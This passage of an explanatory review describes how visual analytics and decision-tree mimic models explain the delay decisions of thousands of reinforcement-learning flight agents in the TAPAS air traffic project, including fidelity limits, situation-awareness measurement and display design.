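# Visual analytics for exploring the decisions and explanations of many interacting reinforcement learning agents

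## What do these tools show, and why are many agents harder to explain than one?

Visual analytics for multi-agent reinforcement learning uses interactive displays to examine what large groups of trained decision-making programs, called agents, do and why. An agent may control a flight, a traffic light, a robot or a unit in a computer game. When hundreds or thousands of agents act at once, nobody can read every decision or explanation, so the displays summarize them and let a person narrow the view to a single decision. In the European air traffic project TAPAS, each of about 6,700 flights a day was an agent, and working air traffic staff tried the display.

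VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* defines the field as combining automated analysis with interactive visualisation to support understanding and decision-making based on very large datasets. Learned agents require substantial automated analysis because a trained network outputs actions without reasons, so another program must compute the reasons before a display can show them.

### Agents, rewards and values

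In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to raise the return. Deshpande and Schneider (2020), in *Vizarel*, define the return as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, or r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81.

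A Q-value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. Many systems train a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Someone who sees that the network estimated 7.2 for waiting and 6.9 for leaving, for example, can tell that the agent preferred to wait, but not why.

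When several agents share an environment, each agent's results depend on what the others do. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) defines a joint policy as a set of individual policies, one per agent, and notes that if a single controller chose for every agent, the number of combined actions would grow exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with two options each have 8 combined actions, while 6,000 such agents have 2 to the power 6,000, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

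Letting every agent learn alone avoids that explosion but makes training unstable, because the other agents keep changing their behaviour. Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperating agents. During training, the algorithm may use information about the whole system, including every agent's actions. In operation, each agent acts on its own observations and whatever communication the design allows.

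With parameter sharing, all agents use one network, and each feeds it its own observations. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) chose this approach for air traffic because it needs only one network, however many flights there are. It also makes explanation somewhat easier because there is only one network to interpret, but thousands of agents still use that network in thousands of different situations.

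### Three flights and one sector

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors, each with a limit on how many flights may enter in a set period, typically an hour. Kravaris and colleagues measure demand by the hourly entry count, which they can take every 20 minutes over overlapping 60-minute windows. A hotspot is a sector and period in which demand exceeds capacity; TAPAS set the threshold at 110% of capacity. The flow manager, who balances demand against capacity before flights depart, can hold a flight on the ground or limit its altitude so that it passes below a crowded sector.

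Suppose, for simplicity, that a sector admits two flights per clock hour, and three flights, A, B and C, are due to enter it at 10:40, 10:45 and 10:50. Each flight is an agent that can either leave on time or wait 20 minutes on the ground, which moves its entry into the hour starting at 11:00. The rewards follow the pattern that Kravaris and colleagues used, in which a flight that avoids every hotspot earns a fixed amount minus a deduction for delay, and a flight in a hotspot receives a penalty. Here, a flight that avoids hotspots earns 1 if it is on time and 0.5 if it is delayed, and any flight in a hotspot earns −1.

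| Flights that wait | Entries 10:00–11:00 | Entries 11:00–12:00 | Reward per punctual flight | Reward per delayed flight | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −1 | – | −3 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 3 | – | −1 | −3 |

The best plan delays exactly one flight, and the rewards do not favour any particular one. If C waits, it is true that the sector was over capacity, but this was equally true for A and B, which left on time. Waiting was the better choice for C because neither of the others waited, so C would earn 0.5 by waiting and −1 by leaving. If A had waited instead, C would have earned 0.5 by waiting and 1 by leaving. Nothing about C differs between the two cases, so its delay has to be explained partly by what A and B did.

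Kravaris and colleagues analyse a two-flight version of this problem as a coordination game, in which players do well only if their choices fit together. Their game can have two Nash equilibria, which are joint choices from which neither flight gains by switching alone. The three-flight example has three, one for each flight that might wait.

If every flight waits, both of the sector's places go unused from ten to eleven, and the hotspot reappears an hour later. Delaying two flights is a milder version of the same mistake, since one of the 20-minute waits is unnecessary. So a decision that looks prudent for each flight on its own can be bad for the group.

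Parameter sharing adds a complication. If A, B and C fed identical observations into one deterministic network, all three would choose the same action, and the table shows that both unanimous choices are bad. Their inputs therefore have to differ. Amato notes that agents with a shared network can still act differently because they observe different histories, and that designers sometimes add an index number for each agent. In the air traffic system, the flights differ in details such as their take-off minute and the time they spend in each sector. An accurate explanation of C's delay might therefore be only that C takes off ten minutes later than A, which an airline would probably find a poor reason.

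If two more flights, D and E, are already scheduled in the hour from 11:00, C's delay clears the ten o'clock hotspot but creates another at eleven. To remove the second hotspot, D might wait until after noon, when it may crowd out another flight. D's delay would then result from a clash among three flights, none of which was originally due in the same hour as D.

Such chains appear to matter in practice. Planners currently regulate congested sectors roughly in order of arrival, without working out the effects elsewhere. Kravaris and colleagues counted the hotspots left in Spanish airspace after such regulation on three days in July 2019. On 5 July, the regulations delayed 1,204 flights and 99 hotspots remained, almost as many as before. On the other two days, 81 and 74 remained, which they judge even worse relative to the starting position. The local fixes left the wider problem largely unsolved,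 but these counts do not show how many of the remaining hotspots the delays themselves caused.

### Number, dependence and length

The example contains three difficulties that are easy to run together.

Many agents are harder to explain than one partly because they make so many decisions. In the system of Kravaris and colleagues, a flight may add a few minutes of delay at every round of the simulation, until it takes off or reaches its maximum. A 13-minute delay is therefore the sum of several choices, interleaved with choices to add nothing. If rounds came every ten minutes, a day would have 144 of them, and 6,000 flights could produce up to 864,000 decisions, each with its own explanation.

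Reading more explanations does not solve the problem of dependence between agents. The state that each flight feeds into the network contains its delay so far, the sectors it crosses and for how long, the hotspots it takes part in, and its take-off minute. None of these identifies another flight. Kravaris and colleagues also left out explicit messages between agents, to avoid the overhead of communication among thousands of them, so there is no record of a negotiation to consult afterwards. An explanation built only from C's inputs can include the hotspot but not the fact that A and B declined to wait.

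Long causal chains also make many agents harder to explain. Even with the full list of who affected whom in each hour, someone asking about D's delay has to trace it back through C to the ten o'clock clash. In real traffic, they have to trace it through many more steps and sectors.

Any of these three problems can occur without the others. Six thousand thermostats in separate houses make many unrelated decisions. Two flights competing for one place depend on each other completely, but a person can quickly understand the whole situation. A single chess program can make a move whose purpose becomes clear twenty moves later. Air traffic has all three problems at once, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, grouping similar flights reduces the amount to read, but it can also obscure the particular interaction that explains an odd delay. Kravaris and colleagues report that the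 explanations become very detailed and large in volume, and that it is very difficult for a person to understand them fully.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers mean several different things by an explanation of an agent, and flight C can illustrate the main ones.

A mimic model is a simpler, readable model, often a decision tree, trained to reproduce the network's outputs. The branch for C might read "if there is one hotspot ahead, take-off is after 09:50 and there is no delay so far, then wait." The mimic's fidelity is the share of cases in which it picks the same action as the network. At 95% fidelity, a mimic of 6,000 decisions would pick a different action in 300 of them, and the branches shown for those 300 would explain actions the network did not choose.

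Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output, for instance most of it to the hotspot and a little to the take-off time. Reward decomposition splits the reward into its parts. If C waits, it gets 1 for being clear of hotspots and loses 0.5 for delay. Seeing both parts lets a flow manager question the trade-off, which the total of 0.5 alone would not. Deshpande and Schneider's prototype plots each component of the reward separately when the components are available, because each usually corresponds to a behaviour the designer meant to encourage or punish.

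A policy summary covers many decisions at once by describing what agents usually do, in what order and with whom. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) extracts strategies from the action sequences of several agents and reports that people in a user study could understand the results at various levels of detail.

People also ask why an agent did not do something else. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, a display that lets users ask an agent why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. They tried it on a taxi task, a block-stacking robot and drug recommendations for HIV patients, and found that it fostered trust and understanding better than text explanations. With many agents, however, the answer to a "why not" question depends on whether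 the other agents can change their choices. Suppose a user asks why C could not leave on time. If A and B keep to their choices, the answer is that a hotspot would follow. If they can choose again, A might wait instead, and C could leave on time without causing a hotspot. The user needs to know which of these the system assumed.

### From explanations to displays

Most designers of such displays still start from a rule in Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". An overview of a day's traffic could be a grid with sectors down the side and hours across the top, darker where demand exceeds capacity. Zooming enlarges one region or one morning. Filtering removes what does not matter for the question, leaving perhaps only flights delayed by more than 15 minutes. Clicking one of these flights shows its details, such as the decision-tree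 branch behind its last delay. Shneiderman also lists three more tasks: relating items to one another, keeping a history of the user's steps, and extracting a subset for use elsewhere. Relating matters most for dependent agents, because the useful question about C is which other flights shared its hotspot.

Linked views help with that task. They are separate charts of the same data, and a selection in one changes the others. In Deshpande and Schneider's prototype, users can click on a moment in the plot of an agent's state to see a picture of the environment at that moment, and a control panel moves the state, action and reward charts together. In an air traffic display, selecting a dark cell in the grid could bring up a list of flights and show their routes on a map.

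Unlike plain charting, visual analytics runs a computation before drawing the overview. A program may group similar flights, rank the decisions by importance or total the delays by cause. Without this step, the overview of 864,000 decisions would be too crowded to read. However, the result depends on how somebody chose to group the flights, and an average can hide a flight that was treated in an unusual way.

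Kravaris and colleagues distinguish two settings that a user of such a display needs to control. Granularity is the level of detail about behaviour, from a single choice in one round to a general way of acting over a period. Scale is the stretch of time and space covered. A flow manager might want fine detail about one sector for two hours, or a coarse account of the whole country for the day, but would rarely want fine detail at the larger scale.

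### Developers, reviewers and operators

What these tools show depends largely on who uses them. A developer trying to find out why training went wrong needs access to the system's internal workings. Deshpande and Schneider designed their prototype for developers. It includes a map of the agent's stored experiences, for checking how varied they are, and connects to a training program with two lines of code. *AutoDOViz* (2023) lists other tools, including ReLVis, which helps data scientists track how changes in training settings alter an agent's behaviour, and DRLViz, which displays an agent's internal memory. Most of the listed tools, as *AutoDOViz* describes them, deal with one agent at a time.

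A reviewer works after the event and has time to judge whether the decisions were sound, but the record may be long. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent for separating aircraft in flight, and a proposed display in which instructors and controllers could replay Mallard's reasoning step by step and compare its choices with expert judgement. Its designers intend the detailed views for offline analysis and for review after a training scenario.

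The live operator has to act while the situation develops and can spare little attention for the inner workings of a network. Flow managers fall somewhere between reviewer and operator. They work from several days to a few hours before departure, so Kravaris and colleagues say they have time to go into the details of a solution. People guiding aircraft already in the air do not have that time, so a good result with flow managers might not apply to them.

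### Situation awareness and how to measure it

For operators, the usual standard is situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving information in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, a flow manager perceives that A, B and C are all due between ten and eleven, comprehends that three entries exceed the capacity of two, and projects that C's delay will clash with D and E. A display that lists every delay could help the manager greatly with perception but not at all with projection.

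*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies, and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. One of the two most discussed, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), stops a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, asks questions about the situation, and checks the answers against the actual situation. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes the procedure in a flight simulator. The experimenters froze the flight six times and asked 38 questions in total, covering the three levels of situation awareness. Participants turned away from the instruments during the questions so that they could not look up the answers, and their score was the number of correct answers.

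In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention a task demanded, how much they had available, and how well they understood what was going on. They do this after the task. Salmon, in *Situation awareness measurement*, credits the technique to Taylor (1990). *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* computes the score by subtracting demand minus supply from understanding, with a further deduction for other factors.

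Moens and colleagues report that most studies comparing the two measures found no significant correlation. One reason may be the way SART is calculated. Suppose two operators both rate their understanding at 5 and their available attention at 6. If one rates the demand at 2 and the other at 6, they score 9 and 5, though they claim to understand equally well. A deeper problem is that people cannot report what they have missed. An operator who never noticed D and E may feel fully aware of the situation and still fail the first question about the eleven o'clock hour. Moens and colleagues also relay the argument that self-ratings track confidence and workload more than awareness, and that people who did well on the task tend to rate themselves higher afterwards.

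SAGAT has the better evidence. In one meta-analysis that Moens and colleagues cite, it detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Some caution is warranted because Endsley, who proposed SAGAT, also wrote much of the comparative work. SA Technologies lists under her name a 2020 meta-analysis on how objective and subjective measures diverge, and a later one comparing SAGAT with a rival probe technique. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is thin, and reviewers disagree over whether its freezes disturb performance. The freezes are also impossible in real traffic. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that operational testing still has no single standard measure.

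The disagreement matters in practice for displays of many agents. A tidy, responsive screen could plausibly raise an operator's confidence, and with it the self-rating, without making the operator any better at predicting the next hotspot. Probes would detect this, but Moens and colleagues note that good questions require a close analysis of the task and do not transfer easily to another. An experimenter can ask about every flight when there are three, but with 6,000 the result will depend a good deal on which flights the questions cover.

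## How is an explanation computed for each of thousands of agents?

TAPAS uses decision trees to explain every delay decision. Its designers first trained a neural network to estimate how good each possible delay would be for a flight, then fitted decision trees to those estimates. The conditions that a flight meets on its way down a tree serve as the explanation. A computer can follow a flight down a tree almost instantly, so it can produce explanations for thousands of flights. It is much harder to establish whether the network based its estimates on the same conditions.

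### A day of small delays

Kravaris and colleagues simulate a day in rounds. In each round, every flight still on the ground adds 0 to 10 minutes to its delay, which gives it 11 options. The simulator then recalculates demand and hotspots for the whole day. *XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023), a follow-up on the same air traffic problem, reports that a round lasts ten minutes and that each flight has 81 inputs.

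Small changes in delay let a flight respond to hotspots that other flights' delays have created. One flight, IBE3340, reached a delay of 100 minutes through 23 changes between steps 4 and 31.

The reward for flight *i* has two cases:

- If the flight is in no hotspot: Rwdᵢ = C − Dᵢ / MaxDelayᵢ
- If it is in one or more hotspots: Rwdᵢ = −CpM × Durᵢ / MaxDur

C is a fixed positive amount, Dᵢ is the flight's delay so far, and MaxDelayᵢ is the maximum delay it may accumulate. CpM is the cost per minute in a hotspot, Durᵢ is the minutes the flight spends in hotspots, and MaxDur is the duration of the day's longest flight. Suppose C is 2, CpM is 50 and MaxDelayᵢ is 100 minutes. A flight with 13 minutes of delay and no hotspots gets 2 − 13/100 = 1.87. A flight that spends 30 minutes in hotspots, on a day when the longest flight lasts 300 minutes, gets −50 × 30/300 = −5.

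Two omissions from the reward formula matter when reading the explanations. The formula leaves out delay when a flight is in a hotspot, so the flight is not penalized for waiting until it is clear of the hotspot. It also leaves out other flights' delays, so a flight that clears a sector for forty others gets no more reward than if it had helped only itself.

The deduction for delay is also linear. If all flights have the same maximum, a 100-minute delay for one flight reduces the group's reward by the same amount as 10-minute delays for ten flights. Kravaris and colleagues list avoiding heavy delays for a few flights among the system's aims, but this part of the reward does not encourage this.

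### One network for every flight

Giving each flight its own network can work for a few agents in a simple problem, but Kravaris and colleagues consider these independent learners inefficient and unstable in a real airspace. If flight C, from the three-flight example, has learned that leaving on time is safe because A usually waits, that lesson is wrong as soon as A's network changes. With more than 6,000 networks changing during training, this happens throughout the airspace, and each network learns from only one flight's experience.

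TAPAS instead trains one deep Q-network on the experience of all flights. After every round, each flight contributes a record of its state, its action, its reward and its next state to a memory that holds 3 million such records. Training draws records from the memory and reduces the squared error

(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

where s and a are the recorded state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ is 0.99. θ stands for the weights of the network in training, and θ⁻ for those of a second copy that changes more slowly, so that the network does not chase a target that moves with every update. If the reward is 1 and the best next action has a value of 200, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199. A network that estimated 195 would move its estimate up towards 199.

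Kravaris and colleagues made three changes to this standard method. First, one copy of the network picks the next action and the other copy values it, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Second, training replays surprising records more often. Without this change, the system failed even with five flights. It resolved every hotspot but imposed unnecessary delays, because good joint solutions were too rare in the memory. Third, when a flight explores during training, it is more likely to try actions that the network rates badly, which exposes the network to the kind of unexpected state that other flights' choices can produce.

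### What the network achieved

Kravaris and colleagues chose days with heavy traffic over Spain. The results below are for delays alone and are averages over ten separately trained models, each tested 100 times. The delay figures exclude delays under five minutes.

| Day in 2019 | Flights | Hotspots before | Hotspots after | Average delay per flight (min) | Flights delayed | Average delay per delayed flight (min) |
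|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 6,676 | 100 | 38.4 | 13.04 | 1,556.5 | 56.15 |
| 8 July | 6,581 | 79 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 1,387.2 | 54.21 |
| 14 July | 6,773 | 92 | 4.8 | 10.72 | 1,645.2 | 44.03 |

The number of hotspots fell by about 95% on 14 July but only 62% on 5 July. Kravaris and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the traffic. Some sectors are over capacity for many consecutive periods, so a delay just moves a flight from one crowded period to the next. Delays can also create new hotspots, so those that remain may not be the original ones.

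The actual regulations on these days left far more hotspots but averaged only 2.70 to 3.29 minutes of delay per flight, roughly a quarter of the delay in the network's solutions. Kravaris and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, and the results do not show that the network can resolve the same hotspots with less delay.

When flights could also accept a lower cruising altitude, the average delay on 14 July fell to 8.08 minutes, with 5.4 hotspots left. Altitude limits alone left 77 hotspots that day because few flights could use them.

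The figures in the table also come from models trained on the same day they were tested on. A model trained on five other days left 23.7 hotspots when applied to 14 July without further training. After 500 more training episodes on 14 July, each one run through the simulated day, it left 5.0, though with an average delay of 13.40 minutes. The original models were trained for 2,100 episodes. The shared network therefore carries over to new traffic, but it needs some retraining to do well. Retraining may change the reasons for its decisions, so the trees that explain them need updating too.

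### Fitting trees to the network

The network outputs 11 Q-values for each flight in each round, one for each delay option. To explain them, Kravaris and colleagues feed states to the trained network, record the Q-values it returns, and train a mimic model to predict them. The mimic consists of stochastic gradient trees, one for each option. Its predicted action is the option whose tree gives the highest value.

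A stochastic gradient tree starts as a single leaf that predicts the same value for every state. As each example arrives, the algorithm subtracts the network's Q-value from the leaf's prediction. This difference is the gradient of the squared error, and the algorithm needs nothing else to adjust a leaf. For example, if a leaf predicts 200 and receives three examples with Q-values of 200, 204 and 208, the gradients are 0, −4 and −8. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, the best adjustment is the negative of their mean, 12/3 = 4, so the leaf's new prediction is 204.

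The algorithm can also split the leaf, for example into flights with at most two hotspots and flights with more. It considers a split whenever the number of examples at a leaf reaches a multiple of 200, and makes the split only if Student's t-test gives strong enough evidence that the apparent improvement isn't due to chance.

The trees' training examples come from 400 simulated days. At first most of the flights' actions are exploratory, so the examples also include states that would rarely occur on a well-run day. The algorithm goes through the examples once and can later learn from another day's examples without starting again.

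Before training, Kravaris and colleagues divide the range of each input into 64 equal intervals, which affects the thresholds in the explanations. In one published example, a flight's existing delay must be at most 3.12 minutes and then at most 1.56 minutes. These are almost exactly the first two boundaries when a range of 100 minutes is divided into 64 parts, so the thresholds probably have no operational meaning. If the take-off minute ranges over the whole day, its intervals are 22.5 minutes wide. The trees could then fail to distinguish two flights that leave ten minutes apart, although for flights like A and C that difference may decide which one waits.

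### One extra minute

To explain a decision, the system takes the tree for the option the network chose and follows the flight's state from the root to a leaf. Each branch on this path tests one input, and Kravaris and colleagues call each test an argument. The system lists the arguments in path order, which the researchers interpret as the order of importance. The trees for the other options supply counterarguments in the same way.

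Their main example is a flight that already had one minute of delay and received one more. The two lists are as follows.

| Position on the path | For adding one minute | For adding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flight is in 3 hotspots | The first hotspot is in sector LECBCCC |
| 2 | The first hotspot is in counting period 26 | The second hotspot is in sector LECPL1W |
| 3 | The existing delay is 1 minute | The second hotspot is in counting period 25 |
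| 4 | The third hotspot is in counting period 26 | The third hotspot is in counting period 26 |
| 5 | The flight spends 19 minutes in its first sector, LECBCCC | The existing delay is 1 minute |

Counting periods start every 20 minutes, so period 26 begins at about 08:40. To compare the lists, Kravaris and colleagues remove the factors that both contain, which are the existing delay and the timing of the third hotspot. In their interpretation, the flight received a minute because of the number of hotspots, the timing of the first one and the time spent in the first sector, while the locations of the first two hotspots and the timing of the second were reasons against it.

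A path explains less than the word "argument" suggests. All the conditions in both lists are true of the flight at the same moment. Each list's conditions pick out a group of similar states, and the leaf holds the value that the tree predicts for that group. The right-hand list doesn't show why a hotspot in LECBCCC should make waiting less attractive. The hotspot might even raise the predicted value of waiting, but not by enough to change the decision. To tell whether a condition raises or lowers the predicted value, a reader would need the value before and after each test. To tell how close the decision was, they would need the final values of both trees.

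Kontogiannis and Vouros come closer to this. They calculate how much each input contributes to the predicted value of two options and report the difference. Averaged over many decisions, the number of hotspots contributed more to the predicted value of adding no delay than to that of adding delay. In the example above, the same input heads the list for adding a minute. Both results can be right, since one is an average and the other is a single case from a different mimic, but a flow manager who had seen only the list could easily draw the wrong general conclusion.

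### How closely the trees match

Kravaris and colleagues report the trees' depth and error size for each delay option, but their fidelity only for each day. The table gives fidelity for solutions that use only delays.

| Day in 2019 | Trees trained on that day only | Trees trained on 22 June, then 3, 4 and 5 July |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 96.57% | 92.76% |
| 3 July | 94.11% | 95.95% |
| 4 July | 90.01% | 92.55% |
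| 5 July | 92.76% | 96.40% |
| 8 July | 94.65% | 94.18% |
| 17 July | 89.54% | 92.11% |

The right-hand column is encouraging because those trees had seen no examples from 8 or 17 July, yet matched the network about as well as trees made for those days, or better. Fidelity on earlier days did not always improve as training continued, although Kravaris and colleagues conclude that it does. Fidelity on 22 June fell by almost four points. Fidelity for 3 July was 98.21% just after the trees had learned from that day, and 95.95% after they had learned from the next two days.

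Continued training also makes the explanations longer. The deepest single-day tree has 28 levels, and after four days the deepest have 35. The published explanations list only five and eight arguments, but the explanation for a flight that reaches one of the deepest leaves could contain more than thirty conditions.

Depending on the option, the average error in the predicted Q-values was between 0.91 and 1.27 after the first day and between 2.34 and 3.21 after the fourth. These errors are small relative to the absolute Q-values of around 200 that Kontogiannis and Vouros report in the follow-up, but they can exceed the differences between the options' values, which determine the choice. For a flight that is clear of hotspots, an extra minute of delay lowers the reward by 0.01 per round if the maximum delay is 100 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to at most 1 over the rest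 of the day, which is less than the average error after the fourth day.

Fidelity nevertheless stayed high, probably because many errors shift all 11 predictions in the same direction and leave their order unchanged. The trees therefore seem better at ranking the options than at showing how much better the chosen one was.

Users can easily miss cases in which the mimic and the network would select different actions. TAPAS always takes its arguments from the tree for the action the network chose, even when another tree gives a higher value, so the list of reasons looks like any other. These mismatches accumulate when a delay builds up over many rounds. If each of IBE3340's 23 changes independently had a 95% chance of a match, the mimic would match all of them only 31% of the time.

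### What the average leaves out

Fidelity depends heavily on how often the network chooses the same action. In most rounds, most flights probably add no delay. The average delay on 5 July was 13.04 minutes, and it would be at most about 16 even if every flight not counted as delayed had four minutes of delay. Since the smallest addition is one minute, the average flight added delay in at most about 16 rounds. If it left around noon, it had 72 rounds, so it added nothing in more than three-quarters of them. A mimic that always predicted "add nothing" would then match the network more than 75% of the time but explain none of the delays.

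The true figure could be much higher. IBE3340 added more than four minutes per change on average. If that were typical, "add nothing" would make up about 95% of all choices, and a mimic that never predicted a delay would beat the 92.76% that the trees trained on 5 July achieved. But one flight is weak evidence of what is typical. Kravaris and colleagues do not report how often the network chose each option, so readers cannot tell how much of the fidelity comes from the decisions that people would want explained.

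*ReShap* (2026) measures the fidelity of trees and two kinds of regression on Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, the recorded play of one trained policy contained only a single action, so a mimic that always chose that action would have had perfect fidelity. *ReShap* omits the logistic regression result there because that method needs at least two actions to tell apart.

A simple remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class when some classes are much more common than others, as in work described in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. For TAPAS, this would mean 11 fidelity scores, one for each delay option. The scores would show the difference between a mimic that matched 99% of the decisions to add nothing but 40% of the decisions to add five minutes, and one that matched 93% of both.

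Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, focus on close decisions instead. They use Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to find states on the boundary between two actions. They then run the trained network on those states and fit a decision tree to its actions. In these states a small change could alter the action, so they are also where a flow manager is most likely to question a delay. However, the method produced only 36 boundary points for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man, which is very few for describing a whole policy.

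A mimic can be accurate on average and still miss what makes a network useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear mimic to its outputs. The mimic accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data. The mimic apparently failed to capture what made the network better than a simple model.

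Predicting costs is a different task from choosing delays, but the same could happen with flights. Most of the benefit of a joint solution may come from a few unusual delays that free a crowded sector, and a mimic could get all of them wrong with little effect on its fidelity.

One way to find out is to let the mimic make the decisions. Kontogiannis and Vouros train the mimic together with the network. Their mimic is a boosted model, in which many trees correct one another's errors, and the network learns partly from the mimic's estimates. After training, the mimic can replace the network and choose the delays, so the explanation would describe the model that makes the decisions.

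Their system left 39.0, 6.0 and 7.0 hotspots on the three July days, slightly more than the ordinary network did. But they define this test as measuring the network's performance with the mimic's help, so it does not show how well the mimic would perform alone. The mimic's fidelity, averaged over training, was between 82% and 91%. Simpler trees with a linear formula in each leaf would have been easier to read, but they failed at the task completely.

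A mimic can perform well in control without behaving like the original. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree learned from a network how to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, whereas the network had pushed smoothly. Similarly, a set of trees for air traffic could clear as many hotspots as the original but delay different flights.

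### Same actions, different reasons

A mimic that matched the network in every decision could still reach those decisions in a different way. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrate this in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* with a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks on the same expert decisions, changing only the random starting point. A model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, found that 82 of them behaved identically.

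Gross and colleagues next ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in them. The rankings differed among the 82 networks. In some, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, and in others the reverse. The published rankings are broadly similar, with the same input always first and fuel always second or third. But the differences mattered when the taxi had to complete seven jobs instead of five. Of five previously identical networks, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 17.6% of the time, and two never succeeded.

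This is the strongest evidence that fidelity cannot establish an agent's reasons, because the behaviour matched exactly. It comes from one small task with a single agent, and sensitivity to small changes is only one way to define what a network relies on. But the TAPAS mimic provides weaker evidence of reasons than any of the 82 networks, because it is a different kind of model from the one it imitates and matches it only approximately. An explanation taken from the mimic may be accurate for the days in its training data but mislead a flow manager about what the network would do in unusual traffic, when an explanation is most useful.

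Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) suggest a more direct test in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They studied whether researchers can use one language model to explain another's answers. They removed sentences from a question one at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. Across pairs of 11 models, the median agreement was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap narrowed when they took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right, so part of the agreement on answers came from both models being correct.

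The same test would be easy to run on flights. An experimenter could remove one hotspot from a flight's inputs, or change its take-off time, and check whether the network and the trees respond in the same way. If the network's preferred delay changes and the trees' does not, the condition the trees display probably did not cause the decision. This would test what a user most naturally infers from the list, that the flight would have received a different delay if the condition had been different, but it would not reveal the network's internal workings.

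### Order on the path

Kravaris and colleagues treat the first argument on a path as the most important. But a test is near the root because it helps to separate the training examples as a whole, so its position indicates little about its effect on a particular flight. Suppose the average prediction at the root is 200. The number of hotspots lowers it to 198, the existing delay to 197, and the timing of the third hotspot to 185. The timing of the third hotspot accounts for 12 of the 15 points, even though the number of hotspots comes first on the path.

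The order is even less reliable when inputs carry similar information. The number of hotspots, their sectors and their counting periods are closely related, so a small change in the training data could put a different one at the top. The same input can also appear more than once. For example, the existing delay is listed with limits of 3.12 and 1.56 minutes, although the second limit makes the first redundant.

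Kontogiannis and Vouros avoid the problem by ranking inputs according to their contribution to the predicted value. In one decision to add two minutes, the sectors of the first and last hotspots and the time spent in the last sector contributed most. The ranking explains the mimic's prediction, so the doubts about fidelity remain, but it is at least specific to the flight in question.

An advantage of the TAPAS trees is that their inputs mean something to the people who use them. By contrast, the first split in a tree that Qian and Zhao extracted for Ms. Pac-Man tests whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173.283, because a network had compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numbers. Qian and Zhao asked participants to work out the agent's next action from such trees, which people can do by comparing numbers, without learning why the agent avoids a ghost.

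### The flights that no argument names

Every argument in the TAPAS lists concerns the flight itself or the hotspots on its route. The flight in the worked example was in three hotspots around 08:40, but the lists do not identify the other flights in those hotspots. Higher fidelity would not add this information, because the network's inputs do not identify other flights either.

The lists also cannot show where a hotspot came from. In D's inputs, a hotspot created by C's delay looks the same as one that was in the original schedule, so D's tree can include it correctly without showing that C's delay caused it. Finding the cause requires comparing the state of the whole airspace before and after C's decision.

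## How can thousands of agents' decisions and explanations fit on a screen?

With ten-minute rounds, the roughly 6,700 flights in a TAPAS day could make as many as 964,800 decisions. Each decision can have 11 lists of conditions, one from the tree for each delay option, for a total of up to 10.6 million lists. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two pixels per decision, which leaves no room for explanations.

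TAPAS avoids showing all the decisions together by using two modules, which Kravaris and colleagues describe. Solution Explorer adds up the flights in each sector and hour, so it can cover a whole day. Sector Explorer shows individual flights around one sector at a time and gives access to the explanations for a selected flight. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a prototype in which these displays ran on a second screen, beside the tool that flow managers use to monitor sectors and create delays.

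### Choosing what to leave out

*Supporting Visual Exploration of Iterative Job Scheduling* (Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the design. It covers scheduling problems in general and uses air traffic as an example, in which a sector is a "machine" and a flight is a "job".

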